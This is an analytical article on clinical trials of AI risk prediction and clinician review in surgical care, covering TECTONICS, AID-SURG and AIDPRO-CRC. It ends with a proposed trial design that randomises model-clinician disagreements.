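The tower had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes. *Protocol for the Effectiveness of an Anesthesiology Control Tower System* (King, Abraham and colleagues, 2019) had set a target of reducing deaths from 2% to 1.5%, a relative reduction of 25%. The interval for death is consistent with a relative reduction of at most 13%, so the trial rules out the targeted reduction across all patients.

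The result doesn't rule out a worthwhile effect on the patients whose cases were reviewed. Tower staff reviewed only about a third of the cases in the support group. If those patients accounted for half of the group's deaths, a 13% fall in deaths overall could mean a 26% fall among them.

Tower staff also reviewed cases only once the patient was in theatre, which was too late for prehabilitation, a smaller operation or a decision not to operate. About 90% of patients had been through a preoperative clinic, where staff had probably dealt with many of the problems the tower might have found. The same anaesthetists treated both groups, so they may have applied the tower's advice to patients in the usual care group.

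TECTONICS tested the tower as a whole, including the alerts, the predictions and the advice from colleagues, so its result can't show that any one part was useless. It also can't show what human review adds to a model, because neither group received care based on the model alone.

Research on sepsis provides some indirect evidence about human review. Rohatgi and Mathur cite a study of an automatic warning system covering 590,000 medical and surgical inpatients. Patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the warning within three hours. Prompt review may have led to earlier treatment. But clinicians may also confirm a warning faster when the ward is quiet or the diagnosis is obvious, and the study didn't compare review with treatment that started automatically.

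### AID-SURG

The most encouraging results for patients come from AID-SURG, the Danish before-and-after study that linked the model's four risk groups to care packages of increasing intensity. Rosen, Ose and Gögenur published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

| Outcome | Before | With the model and new care | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complication index above 20 | 28.0% | 19.1% | 0.63 (0.42–0.92) |
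| Any medical complication | 37.3% | 23.7% | 0.53 (0.36–0.76) |

The comprehensive complication index combines all of a patient's complications into a score from 0 to 100. A single complication that needs a blood transfusion scores 20.9, so a score above 20 doesn't always mean a severe complication. Of the 194 patients treated under the new pathway, about 37 scored above 20, compared with about 54 expected at the earlier rate.

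A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study can't show what caused it. It wasn't randomised, and the hospital introduced the model, which surgeons used as decision support, at the same time as the care packages. Nikitaras and colleagues point out that this design can't separate the model's effect from that of the packages.

The packages might have produced the whole improvement even if surgeons had assigned them by ASA class. Or the model might have helped by directing the most intensive care to the right people. The surgeons' review could have improved the results further, or made them slightly worse by overriding some good estimates. The fall from 28.0% to 19.1% is consistent with all of these explanations, and other changes at the hospital over the same period could also have contributed.

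The University of Copenhagen's publicity for the study, *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence*, gives the AI more credit than this. It quotes one of the researchers as saying the tool reduced complicated cases and readmissions, which fell by 35%, and it estimates savings of about 18,000 Danish kroner per patient. Those savings could be real even if a simple risk calculator would have produced them too.

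Another before-and-after study of colorectal surgery has the same weakness. It matched 479 patients treated after a hospital introduced an algorithm and risk-based care with 1,437 earlier patients. Kidney injury fell from 11.3% to 8.8%, and readmissions fell from 12% to 8.9%. The improvements in both studies make it more likely that risk-based care helps, but neither study shows how much the algorithm or its reviewers contributed.

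### What AIDPRO-CRC can show

AIDPRO-CRC, the Danish randomised trial that follows AID-SURG, removes much of this uncertainty by offering the same four care packages to both groups. The surgeon chooses each patient's risk group, with or without the model's suggestion, and the risk group determines the package. Patients in the two higher-risk groups may wait two to four weeks before surgery to allow time for exercise, better nutrition and treatment of anaemia, while the others have surgery sooner. If the AI-assisted patients do better, the most likely reason is that they were better matched to the care packages.

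The plan has changed considerably since the researchers first registered it. The table compares the early entry reproduced by MedPath with the later one on ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

| | Early entry | Later entry |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Main outcomes | Complications within 30 days | Cost of the care packages, clinicians' opinions of the software, and variation in their recommendations |
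| Status | Not yet recruiting | Recruiting |

When the researchers last updated the registry, in January 2026, four of the seven hospitals were recruiting. Complications are now a secondary outcome, measured over 90 days.

The researchers expect unaided surgeons to put too many patients in the high-risk groups, and they chose the sample size to detect a saving of about $95 per patient. The saving depends on how many patients are in each group and what each care package costs. A model could therefore succeed on this measure by assigning patients to lower-risk groups, whether or not those assignments were right. If moving a patient down one group saved $500, moving 19 of every 100 patients down would save an average of $95 per patient, even if several of the 19 needed the more intensive care.

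The complication results will be needed to judge whether any saving harms patients, and 1,200 patients may be too few. If 19% of patients in the surgeon-only group have a complicated recovery, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 13% in the AI group, but only about a 16% chance of detecting a fall to 17%. If both groups had a rate of 19%, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about four percentage points in each direction, so the trial could miss harm to three patients in every 100.

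The design may also make the AI look less useful than it would be elsewhere. Unaided surgeons still enter the model's 12 inputs, so they have just reviewed a list of important risk factors. The same surgeons may also treat patients in both groups. If they learn from the model that low albumin, a blood protein, often goes with a high estimate, they may apply that to patients in the surgeon-only group.

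A separate simulation will test whether the software makes recommendations more consistent. About 30 doctors will each judge 20 of 75 written cases, ten in the usual format and ten in the new software with the AI estimate. More agreement would suggest that a patient's care depends less on which surgeon she sees. It would not show that the care was better, because doctors could agree by all following the same wrong estimate. The simulation also can't separate the effect of the estimate from that of the software's layout.

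AIDPRO-CRC won't show whether overrides help, because no group receives the model's choice without review. Suppose complications occur in 17% of the AI group and 19% of the surgeon-only group. Without review, the AI group's rate might have been 15%, if surgeons overrode some good estimates, or 18%, if they corrected some mistakes. Comparing patients whose surgeons overrode the model with the rest wouldn't show which is true, because surgeons probably override the model for unusual patients.

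The randomised trial that Singapore General Hospital planned for its CARES-ML model could provide more evidence on outcomes. Even with 9,000 patients, it could easily miss an effect on deaths. If 1% of patients died under usual care and the two groups were equal in size, the model would have to halve deaths for the trial to have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. More common outcomes, such as serious complications, would be a better test.

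### The studies compared

| Study | Comparison | Result | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periop ORACLE | Clinicians with and without a model, randomised | AUROC 0.793 against 0.780 for death and 0.734 against 0.688 for kidney injury | Does the AI improve clinicians' predictions? Not shown |
| Kingwell | Surgeons before and after seeing a model's predictions | Accuracy 49.1% before and 54.8% after | Does the AI improve clinicians' predictions? Perhaps slightly |
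| SORT with clinical judgement | SORT alone against a formula that adds judgement | AUROC 0.900 against 0.920 | Do clinicians improve a tool's predictions? Yes, but the tool was not AI |
| Ren and colleagues | A model against surgeons | Similar accuracy | None of the four |
| TECTONICS | Remote support against usual care, randomised | No difference in four outcomes | Do patients do better? Not detectably |
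| AID-SURG | Patients before and after a new pathway | Complication index above 20 in 28.0% before and 19.1% after | Do patients do better? Probably, but the cause is unclear |
| AIDPRO-CRC | Surgeons with and without a model, same care packages, randomised | Main data collection due to finish in February 2027 | Do decisions change, and do patients do better, with AI assistance? |

### The missing trial

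To measure the value of review, a trial would have to use the same model and care packages for everyone and vary only whether a clinician could override the model's choice. The model's estimate alone would decide the package in one group, while a clinician would check the estimate first in the other. AIDPRO-CRC already has most of what such a trial needs, so a later version could add a model-only group.

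The trial should cover decisions such as who gets prehabilitation or sees a consultant, but not whether to operate. Software could check every patient's data for wrong units and missing results. Ward staff could give extra care to anyone who became ill. Patients could refuse any package. In Europe, data protection law would probably also require patients' explicit consent.

Such a trial would have to be very large, because most patients would get the same package of care with or without review. Suppose clinicians override the model for 8% of patients, and doing so cuts those patients' risk of complications from 30% to 20%. Across all patients, the complication rate might fall only from 20% to 19.2%. A trial would need about 77,000 patients to detect that difference, slightly more than TECTONICS had.

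Randomising only the disagreements would be far more efficient:

1. A clinician reviews every patient and records which package she would choose.
2. If she and the model choose the same package, the patient gets it.
3. If they disagree, the software randomly picks the clinician's choice or the model's.
4. Researchers compare complications between those two sets of patients.

Under the same assumptions, this trial would need about 580 disagreements, which would arise among about 7,250 patients. Clinicians wouldn't accept a random choice for a patient they believed was in danger, and they shouldn't have to. Those patients would get the safer package and the researchers would report them separately, so the trial might miss some of the most valuable overrides.

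The researchers would also need to find out whether clinicians chose the right patients. If the more intensive package helps almost everyone a little, moving patients to a higher risk group will seem to work even if clinicians pick them at random. The trial could test this by also randomly offering the package to some patients whom neither the clinician nor the model had selected. If the patients whom clinicians selected benefited more than these others, the clinicians' judgement would be helping to identify who benefits more from the package. If both groups benefited equally, the hospital could offer the package to more people and spend less time on review.
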